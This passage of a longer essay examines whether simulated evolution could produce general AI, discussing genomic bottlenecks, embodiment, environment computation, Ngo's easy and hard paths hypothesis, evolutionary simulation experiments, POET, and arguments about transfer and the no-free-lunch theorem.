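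A more serious risk is that a candidate inheriting a trained network may score well because of what its ancestors learned, even if it learns badly itself. The designer would have to test candidates on tasks new to the whole lineage and give them time to learn, which would use up some of the saving.

### A compact genome that grows a network

Biological genomes contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) write in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the human genome can hold about 10^9 bits, while a list of every connection in the cortex might take at least 10^15. They call this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and suggest that it may be useful, because compressing a brain's wiring into a small genome could preserve what matters most and drop the rest.

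They tested the idea with two artificial neural networks. The small one acts as a genome. Given the labels of two neurons, it outputs the strength of the connection between them, and repeating this for every pair produces the large network, which acts as the brain. Training alternates between the two:

1. Train the large network briefly on a task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's connections.
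3. Use the small network to generate a new large network, and repeat.

In one experiment, the large network had 636,010 parameters and its task was to recognise handwritten digits. A small network with 1,973 parameters could generate a version of the large network that got 94% right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for random guessing. When the small network had only 613 parameters, the version it generated got 79% right.

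A genome like this could help a designer by cutting the numbers evolution must search over from 636,000 to about 2,000, and by giving each candidate useful abilities from the start of its life. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) found that, with such a genome, the number of parameters they had to train hardly grew as memory tasks got harder. It grew steadily when they trained the connections directly. With smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better.

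A compact genome makes the search smaller but doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the brain it describes. In an image-recognition experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues found that the generated networks started ahead but learned no faster than ordinary ones. A head start on one task can also slow learning on another. Networks generated for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than untrained networks, though a genome trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did help with reading house numbers.

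These two studies also don't show that evolution would find such genomes. Both used gradient descent, a method that calculates which way to adjust each parameter, and Shuvaev and colleagues chose it because evolution is slow and inefficient. Others have used evolution on smaller problems, but nobody has done so for anything close to general intelligence. Fehrman and colleagues evolved their wiring programs. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved the probabilities of connections between types of neuron, producing networks with some innate control of movement.

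### Bodily limits on the brain

A blog essay, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, lists limits on biological brains that need not apply to artificial ones. Brains use a lot of energy and have to get rid of heat. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can't get much wider in an animal that walks upright. Smaller neurons would fit closer together and communicate faster, but ours are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. In a much larger brain, signals between distant regions might arrive too late to be useful.

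Shulman and Bostrom add that greater intelligence can mean slower maturation. A child that takes longer to grow up is more likely to die before reproducing. A body also has to spend energy repairing injuries.

Removing these limits can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a larger brain, which helps it find 2% more food but raises its need for food by 3%. Natural selection will tend to remove the mutation, but it would be an advantage for simulated agents that don't have to eat.

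However, computation would soon replace food as the limit on brain size. If larger brains score even slightly better and carry no penalty, brains will keep growing until each test takes too long to run. The designer would have to penalize candidates for the computation they use.

Some limits may also be worth keeping. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without a genomic bottleneck, which limits the size of the genome, it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. Networks generated from a compact genome ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The bottleneck apparently kept the network from relying on tricks that worked only in one setting.

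### Why removing the body subtracts nothing from the total

The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, includes only the computation done by nervous systems, so simulating agents without lungs, livers or the rest of the body does not directly reduce it.

Simulating a body would increase E in the formula for the time to success. The earlier running times are based on E being zero, so a designer who decides that agents need bodies has to add the bodies' computation to those totals.

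Leaving out the body could still reduce N / S indirectly. Apart from the gain from more focused selection, simulated brains wouldn't need the parts that control breathing or digestion. If those parts did half of a brain's computation, removing them would halve the computation required. If they did 90%, removing them would reduce it by one order of magnitude, but the designer needs a reduction of 11.5 orders of magnitude to finish in ten years.

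For simple animals, even that calculation makes little sense. Almost everything a nematode's nervous system does involves moving, feeding or reproducing. Without a body, the nervous system would need some other task, and the designer would have to show that this task was an equally good starting point for intelligence.

### Whether bodies help intelligence evolve

Supporters of *embodied cognition* argue that intelligence depends on the body as well as the brain. A well-designed leg, for example, absorbs shocks by itself, so the brain has less to control. On this view, a designer who leaves out the body may also leave out part of what made intelligence easy to learn.

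Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, ran what was then the largest simulation to combine the evolution of bodies with learning. Each run began with 576 agents with bodies made of a spherical head and cylindrical limbs. Every agent had a neural network that started from random settings and learned to control the body over 5 million interactions with the environment. The researchers scored each agent by its performance at the end of training. They then repeatedly picked four agents at random, copied the best one's body with a mutation, and removed the oldest agent from the population. Each offspring was trained from scratch and inherited nothing its parent had learned.

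A run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. The researchers used three environments:

- flat ground
- ground with hills, steps and rubble
- the same rough ground, with a box that the agent had to push to a target

They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or manipulating a ball. Bodies that evolved with the box did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight. When training was cut to a fifth, bodies from both kinds of rough ground did better than those from flat ground on all eight.

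Evolution also produced bodies that were easier to learn to control. Within ten generations, agents needed half as much time on average to reach a fixed level of performance. One agent's eighth-generation descendant reached its ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time and ended with twice the score. The researchers had not selected for fast learning. They found that the later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control and so improved both learning speed and the final score.

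This is good evidence that an evolved body can make learning to move easier, but much weaker evidence that bodies lead to general intelligence, because the learning algorithm never changed, so no agent evolved a better way to learn, and all the tests were physical. A stable body may even reduce the need for a clever brain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it could free the brain to learn more complex things, but their experiment didn't test this.

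Later work has searched the same space of bodies more thoroughly. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) describes LOKI, a system that sorts bodies into 40 groups and trains one shared controller for each group. LOKI tested about 3 million bodies instead of 4,000, with 78% fewer steps of simulated physics. Its bodies also did better on new tasks, earning about twice the reward on some. But the computation per body fell by only about 40%, so on the published figures the total rose almost 500-fold. LOKI also replaced mutation with random sampling within each group, partly because searching by small mutations tended to get stuck at local optima. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) instead uses one compact "gene" to generate both the body and its controller, so a change to the gene alters both.

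LOKI's design also takes into account the danger of rewarding early success. When all bodies compete with each other, the search can favour those that learn quickly over unusual ones that need longer training, such as bodies that move by spinning.

However, today's general AI systems, which learned mainly from text, have wide abilities without ever having had a body. This is strong evidence that a mind can reason and solve problems without a body of its own, but weaker evidence that intelligence can evolve without one. People with bodies wrote the text, and it describes the physical world in great detail. A population evolving from nothing has no such text, so it might need a body to discover what the AI systems could read.

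### Where to start the run

A designer also has to decide how much of the early history of life to skip. A later start leaves less to evolve, but the designer has to supply more.

| Starting point | What the run skips | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Nothing except the formation of a suitable planet | Rules from which self-copying can arise, and a way to notice when it has |
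| Single cells | The origin of life | Genes and a working method of copying them |
| Simple nervous systems | The evolution of cells and neurons | Neurons, and a genetic code that can describe much better brains |
| A ready-made learning network | Much of the evolution of brains | A learning method capable of supporting general intelligence |

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues that every added assumption may be wrong and so prevent intelligence from appearing, while every assumption left out requires more computation. Hannun proposes choosing the starting point that minimises

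complexity of the most advanced organism + time from then until human intelligence

Early organisms are simple to simulate, but reaching general intelligence from them would take billions of years of evolution. Starting from apes would leave much less evolution to simulate, but apes are too complicated to build. Hannun estimates that the total difficulty is lowest when starting from the first large multicellular organisms, which appeared around a billion years ago, somewhat before the first nervous systems.

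The answer depends on Hannun's judgement of how complex each organism was, and on how one converts complexity and time into the same units. Someone with little computing power should give more weight to time, and so start later. On the estimates so far, even starting at the first nervous systems takes far too much computation, so starting earlier is also infeasible.

Starting the simulation at six million years ago instead of 600 million would reduce the computation by only two orders of magnitude if it still included all animals, assuming, as Cotra's estimate does, that animals performed about the same amount of computation every year. Today's largest data centre would still need about 30 billion years. The much lower figure for simulating only hominins came mostly from leaving out all the other animals.

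Hannun suggests starting with a genetic code, a fitness function and a method of reproduction, and letting some or all of them evolve. This would make a poor initial choice less damaging. But letting the fitness function evolve seems dangerous, because the population could drift towards tests that are easy to pass.

Starting with a ready-made learning network would save the most computation, but it also requires the largest assumption. Gupta and colleagues did this, giving every agent a standard learning algorithm and evolving only the body. Someone trying to produce general intelligence would more likely keep the body fixed, or leave it out, and evolve the network's structure and the way it learns. But selection can improve only the parts that the designer allows to vary. As with the choice of a first nervous system, the fixed parts may make general intelligence impossible. Trying several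 different networks would reduce that risk, but each would get only a share of the available computation.

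## Building an environment that rewards general intelligence

Biological evolution took place in a world that already had sunlight, soil, weather and prey, but a computer has to calculate everything that a simulated agent perceives or acts on. The running times given so far assume that simulating the environment takes no computation (E = 0). They also assume that the agents live in an environment that rewards general intelligence, and designing one may be harder than supplying the computation.

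### The computation a world requires

Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only brains. A computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in to work out what their neurons would do, just as a computer that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the network that chooses the moves. If simulating that world took much more computation than simulating the brains, 10^41 FLOP would not be an upper bound.

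Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere consulted, thought that an extra 10% of computation for the environment would be negligible given the uncertainty of the estimate. An environment that took as much computation as the brains would be a concern, one that took ten times as much would make the anchor a mistake, and one that took 10^10 times as much would be a disaster.

Published figures for the environment span 32 orders of magnitude:

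- Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and fight in a world made of blocks. From its recommended hardware, Sempere estimates that it needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt run this for the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate and get 5 × 10^27 FLOP.
- The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, could simulate the atmosphere at up to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running it for as long would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP.
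- Ahuja and Schmidt also list Erdil's 10^45 FLOP, which he derived from the Landauer limit, as a figure for the whole Earth, though they doubt that it covers the environment.
- *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, argues for simulating molecules. What evolves is DNA, so on this view a brain's activity has no better claim to count as evolution's computation than the activity of a heart or of the outside world. The essay allows 1 FLOP/s per atom, 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people and a factor of a million for everything else. Over 10^16 seconds that makes 10^60 FLOP, not the 10^70 printed in the essay.

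| Environment | E in FLOP | E divided by Cotra's N | Time at 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 | 2 months |
| One simulated atmosphere | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 | 13 years |
| Erdil's figure for the Earth | 10^45 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^16 years |
| Every molecule | 10^60 | 10^19 | 3 × 10^31 years |

The atmospheric figure is too high for what it describes. The Earth Simulator simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, so 600 million years would take closer to 10^28 FLOP. The molecular figure is much too low because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, every atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary.

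The environment would need more than the negligible computation shown in the first two rows, because one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. Giving each worm its own copy would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as all the brains in Cotra's estimate. A humanlike brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, by contrast, would do 2,000 times as much computation as the game around it. The environment therefore takes up the largest share of computation early in a run, when brains are small.

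Agents could share a world instead. In the discussion that followed Sempere's essay, a defender of the anchor calculated that using 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, a bit less than half of what the brains use, would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface. That is more than Minecraft needs, but each square would contain about 200 million worms, and events at its edges would have to be consistent with events in neighbouring squares.

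Comparing E with 10^41 FLOP also makes the environment look less demanding than it is. In ten years, today's largest data centre could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which the agents and their world would have to share. Running about sixty copies of Minecraft for 10^16 simulated seconds each would use all of it. A designer who finds a way to skip most of evolutionary history also needs less compute for the environment, because the world doesn't have to run for as long.

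### How much detail the agents need

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. One idea was to simulate only as much detail as the sharpest senses of any human ancestor could detect, but microbes too small for any ancestor to see still affected how our ancestors evolved. They also realised that an estimate for a smaller and simpler world would rest on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, rather than on what it had.

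Defenders of the anchor reply that a world can be rich without being detailed. Cotra thought that some abstract mathematical environments might take very little computation and still support extremely intelligent agents, though she was not confident of this. Go is a small-scale example. Its rules fit on a page and a computer can update the board almost instantly, yet people have studied it for thousands of years. As Cotra understood it, programs that play video games take roughly as much computation as the games themselves. She expected the agents' share of the computation to grow, because larger networks could keep getting better at the same game.

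Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks almost all the relevant complexity in nature comes from other organisms, much as most of the difficulty of Go comes from the opponent. A simulation of evolution has to run those organisms anyway. The rest of the environment is physics, which would take an enormous amount of computation to reproduce exactly, but Christiano doubts that human intelligence depended on the exact details. For example, materials have to break under stress, but an invented set of complicated rules for how they break would work about as well as real chemistry. The difference would start to matter when the agents built technology that relied on those details, and by then they would already be intelligent.

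A simulation could use invented physical rules and still support skills like stone toolmaking, as long as the rules are consistent enough to learn. Our ancestors were striking flakes off stones long before modern humans appeared, and although that skill depends on how stone breaks, a similar skill could develop under different rules.

A better objection is that most organisms have no brain. Bacteria, plants and immune systems solve difficult problems without neurons, and animals have to deal with the results. N leaves out this problem-solving, so a designer who wants to simulate it has to add it to E. For plants that the agents only eat, a simple rule for regrowth might be enough. Parasites that keep evolving ways around their hosts' defences would take much more to simulate, but a designer might prefer to leave them out.

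Christiano's argument also works better late in a run than at the start. Opponents make the environment demanding only if they are capable, and agents in a random first generation are not. Something else in the environment has to reward the first improvements.

### Easy paths and hard paths

A detailed world full of rivals may still not favour general intelligence. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo separated two questions about any environment used to train an AI. The first is how much better a generally intelligent agent would do there than a narrow one. The second is whether small improvements lead from simple agents to generally intelligent ones, or whether most routes end in narrow skills that no small change improves on. An environment can give general intelligence a large advantage and still leave most agents stuck with narrow skills.

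The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments meet both criteria, while the *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many separate tasks. Ngo was describing networks trained by gradient descent, but the distinction applies equally to evolution, which also moves by small steps.

Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously mainly because of the history of AI. Researchers once expected that a program would need something like general intelligence to play chess well, but they built programs that beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else. The same happened with Go and the strategy game StarCraft. He concluded that neural networks become good at exactly what they get feedback on. Anyone who proposes a set of tasks that would require general intelligence should explain why their expectation is better than those earlier ones.

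Our own existence does not settle the matter, because of the observation selection effect. Ngo therefore looked at what our ancestors' environment contained, and listed features that may have pushed them towards general intelligence:

- living in large groups, with a need to coordinate when hunting
- the extra calories in meat, especially cooked meat
- sexual selection, complicated by the possibility of infidelity
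- a long childhood with close ties to parents
- the benefits of teaching, and of noticing when others break the group's norms
- dexterous fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses

If any one of these features would have been enough to produce general intelligence, a designer has many options. If all of them were needed, the designer has to reproduce the combination, and there are probably other important features nobody has thought of.

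Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the effects of the environment from those of the physical limits on brains. In it, an animal species gets as many neurons as a human has, without its brain becoming larger or heavier or using more energy. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years with no humans around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it.

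He expected that most would use the extra neurons for narrow skills that suit their way of life, and would not get as far as advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from communicating, and language may have little value even for social ones, since no other species has a rudimentary version. Others lack limbs that could handle complicated tools. Some might quickly get so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would not benefit them.

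Nobody can run the experiment that would test this judgement, and Ngo also noted that the selection effect affects it. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so they probably shared most of our luck. Even distant relatives may share features that mattered, such as sexual selection, which is ancient, and the limited storage of DNA (the genomic bottleneck), which may have kept brains from settling into narrow tricks. A simulation would have neither unless its designer included them.

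### Objections to the hard paths hypothesis

Ngo's imagined animals evolve by natural selection, whereas a designer can reward language or tool use directly. But the agents need something to talk about and something to make tools from, so the designer still has to build a world where those abilities can develop gradually.

Ngo thought that tool use would be especially hard to build into such an environment. Even the best video games of the time allowed far less than a person can do with a stick and some string. Games usually allow only the interactions their programmers thought of, but general tool use requires discovering new ones.

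Ngo's critics had a stronger case with language. Speaking and understanding are each of little use without the other, so it is hard for either to evolve first. Complex technology is similar, because the abilities needed to create it may bring little advantage before it exists. A critic suggested that such problems explain why evolution took so long, and pointed out that an AI trained on human language doesn't face them. Ngo accepted this and changed his essay. This only partly solves the problem for simulated evolution, because a population that has to invent its own language still faces it.

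Another critic denied that environments were holding AI back. The critic said that a lack of good simulators had not kept anyone from mastering Go, and that there were plenty of old Atari games that no single program could play well. Ngo replied that this was the wrong test, because even if progress on existing tasks depends on computing power and algorithms, a different task might have brought general intelligence closer. He asked whether researchers would know what to train their systems on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

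That question applies with even more force to simulated evolution, which assumes far more computing power than 10,000 times what Ngo's contemporaries had.

The best evidence against Ngo's view came from language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had learned only to predict text but could do a surprising variety of things. Ngo agreed that this made the environment look less important than he had thought, but he found it plausible that training on language alone would stop short of reasoning. Today's general AI systems do reason. Predicting text alone may not have been enough, since developers also train these systems on problems whose answers a computer can check. Still, assembling a suitable environment turned out to be much easier than the hard paths hypothesis suggested. Those environments consist largely of what people have written, so the hypothesis could still be true of worlds in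 which agents have only each other and their surroundings.

### Specifying the brains to search

In *a review of the bio anchors report*, a 2022 critique of Cotra's forecast, Jennifer Lin argues that an environment is only one of three things needed to rerun evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the other two as a way to connect brains to the world, such as simulated senses and limbs, and a specification of the space of possible brains to search.

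A programmer simulating evolution has to specify which brains are possible, whereas in nature chemistry and genetics determined this. Lin thinks that the space evolution searched was much larger than the space of AI designs in 2020, and that nobody knows how to describe it. Brains have more complicated connections than the AI systems of 2020 had, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. The rules by which a brain's state changes from moment to moment are also more complicated, and its structure changes during life.

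Lin suggests putting an upper limit on the search by calculating how long it would take to try every design in the space. The limit would be useless in practice. A nematode's 302 neurons could have about 91,000 one-way connections between them. If each connection is either present or absent, there are more than 10^27,000 possible wirings, even ignoring connection strengths. A search can succeed only if good designs lie close to other good designs, which depends on how the designer describes the designs.

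A designer may define a space so narrow that it contains no general intelligence, which makes L infinite, or so wide that the search never finds one. A critic who debated this with Lin described her worry as the possibility that researchers would make one of these mistakes even with 10^44 FLOP, because the brain relies on some special design outside the range of current algorithms. He estimated that Lin thought this about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, and he considered his own 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description of the dispute and concluded that people's guesses about the special design may affect their forecasts more than the whole FLOP calculation does.

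The success of AI since then supports the critic on one point. Networks of a kind that existed in 2020 became highly capable when they were made much larger and trained in more ways. A designer could therefore search among networks of that kind with some confidence that some of them are intelligent. However, developers found the capable networks by gradient descent, which does not show that mutation and selection could find them too.

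### Hide-and-seek

Researchers have tested whether agents can supply each other's challenges. In the best-known experiment, from 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had small teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by taking the ramps away before the seekers could use them. The agents received rewards only for hiding or finding, not for building or climbing. Each new strategy created a problem for the other side, and researchers call such a sequence of problems an *autocurriculum*.

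This supports Christiano's view that a simple world can become demanding when it contains capable opponents. However, OpenAI trained both teams by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's network after trial and error so that it earns more reward. This is not simulated evolution, because the agents did not reproduce or inherit mutations. Their skills also stayed within a game that OpenAI had designed, with objects that happened to be useful in it.

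Other projects have used more open worlds. In Neural MMO, agents learn to survive in a large multiplayer game, but the experiments used at most 128 agents at a time, and the agents did not reproduce. In JaxLife, agents evolved in a world with programmable robots, but the population was limited to 256.

### An evolving population of 60,000

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, the October 2025 Harvard study in which agents evolve under natural selection, used populations hundreds of times larger. The largest had more than 60,000 agents.

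An agent needs water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy. Bodies are made of biomass, and an agent must collect enough of it before it can reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changes, and a dead agent's biomass stays where it fell. Energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass. Agents weaken with age. They can rest, move, eat, reproduce and, in some experiments, attack, which kills every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker.

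Each agent's brain is a network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. It receives information about the agent's condition and the square it is on. In some experiments, it also receives a compass reading or a view of the surrounding seven-by-seven patch. A newborn gets a copy of its single parent's network, with a small random change to every parameter.

The main experiment was set on a beach with sea along one side. The agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of these wandered ashore, could not find the way back and died there, so biomass gradually moved from the sea to the land. In one run without compasses, nearly all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died about 60,000 steps later.

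In a matching run with compasses, some agents began to walk inland, eat the biomass left by dead agents and return to the water. The researchers call this *mining*, and say it has occurred when the uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. The miners cleared the beach within about 50,000 steps, and the population survived for all two million steps of the run. The table gives the results of four runs under each condition.

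| Squares per side | Agents at the start | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: extinctions | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs is a small sample, so the researchers added 192 more at two of the world sizes. Populations in the 512-square worlds discovered mining at about six times the rate of those in the 128-square worlds and died out at about one twenty-fifth of the rate.

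The researchers compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones to test whether a large world does better only because it amounts to many small worlds side by side. Each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. Among agents with compasses, mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the small ones, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves time for other kinds of agent to develop.

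World size also changed which brains could succeed. In the 256-square world, every population with the smallest networks died out, and so did half of those with the largest. In the 512-square world, networks of both sizes learned to mine. A designer who tested brains in small worlds to save compute could therefore have rejected designs that work in larger ones.

In a separate set of experiments, the whole world was ocean and the agents could attack. In the biggest world, populations that could see averaged about 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for those that could not. Sighted agents moved less and ate more, which suggests that they had evolved to head for visible food. They attacked less than a quarter as often, but killed about three times as many agents per attack. When the researchers halved the damage from each attack, agents attacked less often and populations grew.

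These results show that useful behaviour can evolve without a fitness function, in a run that takes about 14 hours or less on a single chip. The behaviour is very simple. On an island or a narrow strip of land, an agent can mine by walking in one direction until it gets back to water, and every population there learned to do this. Around a lake or a channel, where no such rule works, some populations died out.

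The agents also have no memory, and their networks do not change during their lives, so what they do depends only on what they sense at that moment and on chance. Because they cannot learn, the experiment could not produce general intelligence however long it ran. The researchers left memory out to keep the networks small and the experiment simple. Agents that learn would need larger networks, and probably a world in which remembering things is useful.

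The experiment also shows how E and N compare in practice. A network of this size performs about 45,000 FLOP per step, so if a step stands for one second, each agent has a brain somewhat more powerful than Cotra's nematode. The largest ocean world ran at 40 steps a second, so its brains together needed about 10^11 FLOP/s, on a chip that can perform about 10^15. Much of the difference probably comes from time spent moving data, not from the world's physics. Even so, counting only the brains would underestimate the chip time by a factor of nearly 10,000, though that factor would be smaller if the brains were larger.

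At forty steps a second, simulating 600 million years in one-second steps would take 15 million years. Using more chips would allow a larger world but would not necessarily make it run faster, because each step cannot start until the previous one finishes. Splitting the population into many small worlds would avoid some of this delay, but evolution did worst in small worlds.

### Environments that computers generate

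If nobody knows which environment leads to general intelligence, a computer could try many. Clune, who saw this as the hardest part of his plan for general AI, had worked on an early system of the kind called POET, which he published in 2019 with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments are obstacle courses. The system works like this:

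1. Start with one walker on an easy, flat course.
2. Make altered copies of the courses, for example with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground.
3. Keep the new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
4. Improve each walker on its own course.
5. From time to time, try walkers on each other's courses, and replace any walker that a newcomer beats.

POET produced courses that its walkers could cross but that walkers trained on them directly could not. Training a walker on a series of courses that led step by step to the hard one often failed too. The walkers that succeeded had often trained earlier on a course that did not look like preparation for the hard one. This agrees with Lehman and Stanley's earlier finding that stepping stones are hard to recognise in advance. POET gets around this by keeping many courses going at once.

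However, it can combine only the obstacles its programmers provided, such as gaps and stumps, and no sequence of those will reward a walker for talking. Lin's point about brains therefore applies to environments too, because somebody has to specify the space of possible environments, and that space has to include some with an easy path to general intelligence.

Language models can widen the range of environments. LLM-POET, which Fuma Aki and colleagues published in 2024, uses one to create and alter the environments. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, generates a world from a written description, and a person or an agent can then explore it. It could keep such a world consistent for only a few minutes, which is far too short for an agent to grow up, let alone for a population to evolve. It also runs a large neural network to produce every frame, so simulating the environment may take more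 computation than simulating the agents in it.

These systems also change what the proposal would demonstrate. A language model can suggest environments with markets, quarrels or puzzles because people have written about such things. With its help, a designer no longer has to think of every feature on Ngo's list, but the population then evolves in a world built from human knowledge.

How a system chooses which environments to keep matters as much as how it produces them. POET keeps courses of moderate difficulty, but an environment can stay moderately difficult indefinitely while rewarding only narrow skills. To favour environments that lead towards general intelligence, the system would need to measure progress towards it, which brings back the problem of writing a fitness function. Assessing each environment also takes computation, because the system has to run agents in it. If only one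 in a thousand worlds has an easy path to general intelligence, trying them all takes about a thousand times as long as running that world alone, unless short trials can rule out the others.

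## Whether the evolved abilities would be useful to people

Simulated evolution could produce agents that solve every problem in their own world but are of no use to people. General intelligence covers a wide range of tasks, but these agents would have evolved only on tasks in the simulation. Whether they could also write software, treat diseases or prove theorems depends on transfer, which means successfully using an ability gained in one environment in a different one.

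### The case that intelligence depends on its environment

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued against expecting abilities to transfer much from one environment to another. Crivello quotes his summary, "Intelligence is situational", in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet meant that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.

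Chollet's main example, which the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week* (2017) reprints, is a newborn human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. A baby's brain has reflexes suited to hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Chollet thought it would probably fail to control eight arms and would soon die. He saw human intelligence as specialised for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

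The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby reached a similar view from studying human minds. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he proposed that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. Evolution got around this by bundling many specialised programs, such as one for spatial relations and another for reading emotions. Each spread because it helped our ancestors leave descendants in a particular setting, and none had to solve problems in general. Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence.

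The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to ranking minds on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he describes human intelligence as one very specific kind among a vast number of possible kinds, and expects a mind that does everything to do each thing worse than a specialist.

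Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, objected that these algorithms can learn about the real world only as far as their simulations are accurate, and that simulations of most real situations are badly incomplete. By his count, the method used by John Koza, a pioneer of evolving computer programs, had produced about twenty useful inventions in about twenty years, mostly electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate.

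If these critics are right, a simulated population would become very good at living in its own world and perhaps at nothing else. After decades of computing time, a designer might have only the equivalent of an octopus, an impressive animal that can't do the work people need done.

The octopus example is weaker than it looks, because it tests inborn skills more than the ability to learn. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky allowed that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms. But he argued that people could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. They would be using their general ability to learn, which is the ability the designer wants to evolve.

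### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Chollet also argued from the *no-free-lunch theorem* that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to this theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance when you average over all possible problems.

A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose you toss a coin three times and have to predict the third result from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two results are, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so any rule is right for exactly four of the eight. Predicting the same result as last time is therefore as accurate as predicting the opposite, and neither works better than guessing.

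The theorem depends on giving every possible sequence equal weight. Most long sequences have no pattern at all, so a world made of them would contain nothing to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, which is also the measure in Legg and Hutter's formula. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

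Real data from very different sources has some of the same kinds of pattern. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The images looked nothing like photographs, but the networks still fitted the correct answers better than random ones. They also found that language models assign higher probabilities to simple sequences even before training. They argue that a flexible learner with a bias towards simple explanations can therefore handle a wide range of real problems.

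Yudkowsky makes the same point with three ways of predicting a biased coin:

- Always give heads a 73% chance. This is the best possible rule if the coin's true chance of heads is 73%, and a bad one for most other coins.
- Use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, give heads a chance of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). This rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get close to 73%, but it can also learn that a different coin lands heads only 7% of the time.
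- Look for patterns in the order of the results, as a person does. Someone who sees heads, tails, tails repeat many times can predict the next result almost perfectly. Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the results are heads.

Each rule works in more situations than the one before it, and the more general rules do only slightly worse where a simpler rule is best. With a perfectly fair coin, for example, Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as always predicting a 50% chance of heads. So although Tooby's iron law is true over all possible worlds, the penalty for generality can be small in worlds with regular patterns.

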